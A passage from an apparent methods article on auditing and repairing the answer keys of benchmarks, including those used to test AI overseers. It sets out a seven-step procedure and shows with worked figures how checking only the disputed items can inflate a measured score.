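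Experts can also over-correct. In one revision, they told the agent to report a difference as a decimal and not as a percentage, although the scoring already accepted both. But they had not corrected a reference solution that silently dropped two samples, an omission that all five models noticed.

### Repairing a key without over-cleaning it

Some steps in the procedure below come from these audits. The others are inferences from problems that came up during the audits, and none of the studies tested the whole procedure.

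1. Check labels that nobody disputes as well as those that an overseer's verdict contradicts. Dong read every flag on a clean item in two of the science studies, and OpenAI concentrated on problems that a model failed. Both are efficient ways to find mistakes, but they can bias the repaired score. Adding a random sample of undisputed items is an inference.

2. Judge each item before looking at the results. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro for OpenAI studied the description, tests and reference solution, and formed their own view before they saw the automatic analysis. Hiding which oversight method would gain from a changed label goes a step further, and is an inference.

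3. Distinguish undetermined items from hard ones. In the same audit, the investigating agents could read the surrounding code, because it often settles what looks ambiguous in the description alone. Keeping every item that extra context or time settles, however few overseers get it right, is an inference.

4. Correct the key and leave the item alone where possible, as with the empty list in `last_page`. This is an inference too.

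5. Record the evidence and the reason for every change. BenchGuard does this for each finding, and Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve each repair. Publishing the removed items with the reasons is an inference. A reason such as "the test required a function name that the description didn't mention" justifies a removal, but "most reviewers missed it" does not.

6. Report undetermined items separately. OpenClawBench already keeps its unresolved agent records in their own group. Scoring whether the overseer recognises that the answer is open follows the example of Canavan and colleagues.

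7. Publish the results before and after the repair. Tu and colleagues do so for ScienceAgentBench, whose authors corrected defects that BenchGuard had flagged. One model's success rate rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, while a score for another fell from 43.1% to 41.2%. For a test of overseers, it is an inference that the evaluator should publish both hit and false-alarm rates for every method compared.

The bias in the first step can be large. Suppose an overseer agrees with the key on 160 of 200 items, and the key is wrong on 10 of those 160 and on 10 of the other 40. The overseer's real score is 80%, because the two sets of errors cancel out. If the evaluator checks only the 40 disagreements, the measured score rises to 85%, even though every correction is right.

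A defect found in one item may also be in others that the overseer passed. In Dong's study of scientific results, nine items labelled clean contained the false statement about the input file, and the auditing model flagged seven of them for it. An evaluator who relabelled only those seven would turn seven false alarms into hits, but would still count the other two as correctly passed.

Blind judging is difficult to arrange. Dong tried to have a model review one study without knowing its conclusions, but two of the files that the model was told to consult contained them. Whoever judges the labels also needs the same evidence about every item. In one of Dong's comparisons, a model rated whether descriptions determined the expected answer, for defects that the auditors had missed and ones they had caught. Of the 53 entries in the caught group, 42 didn't show an input on which the function failed,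 and the model answered "cannot tell" for all 42. As a result, the expected answers seemed 54 percentage points more likely to be undetermined for the missed defects. After the missing inputs were restored and the model rated everything again, the difference was 20 points.
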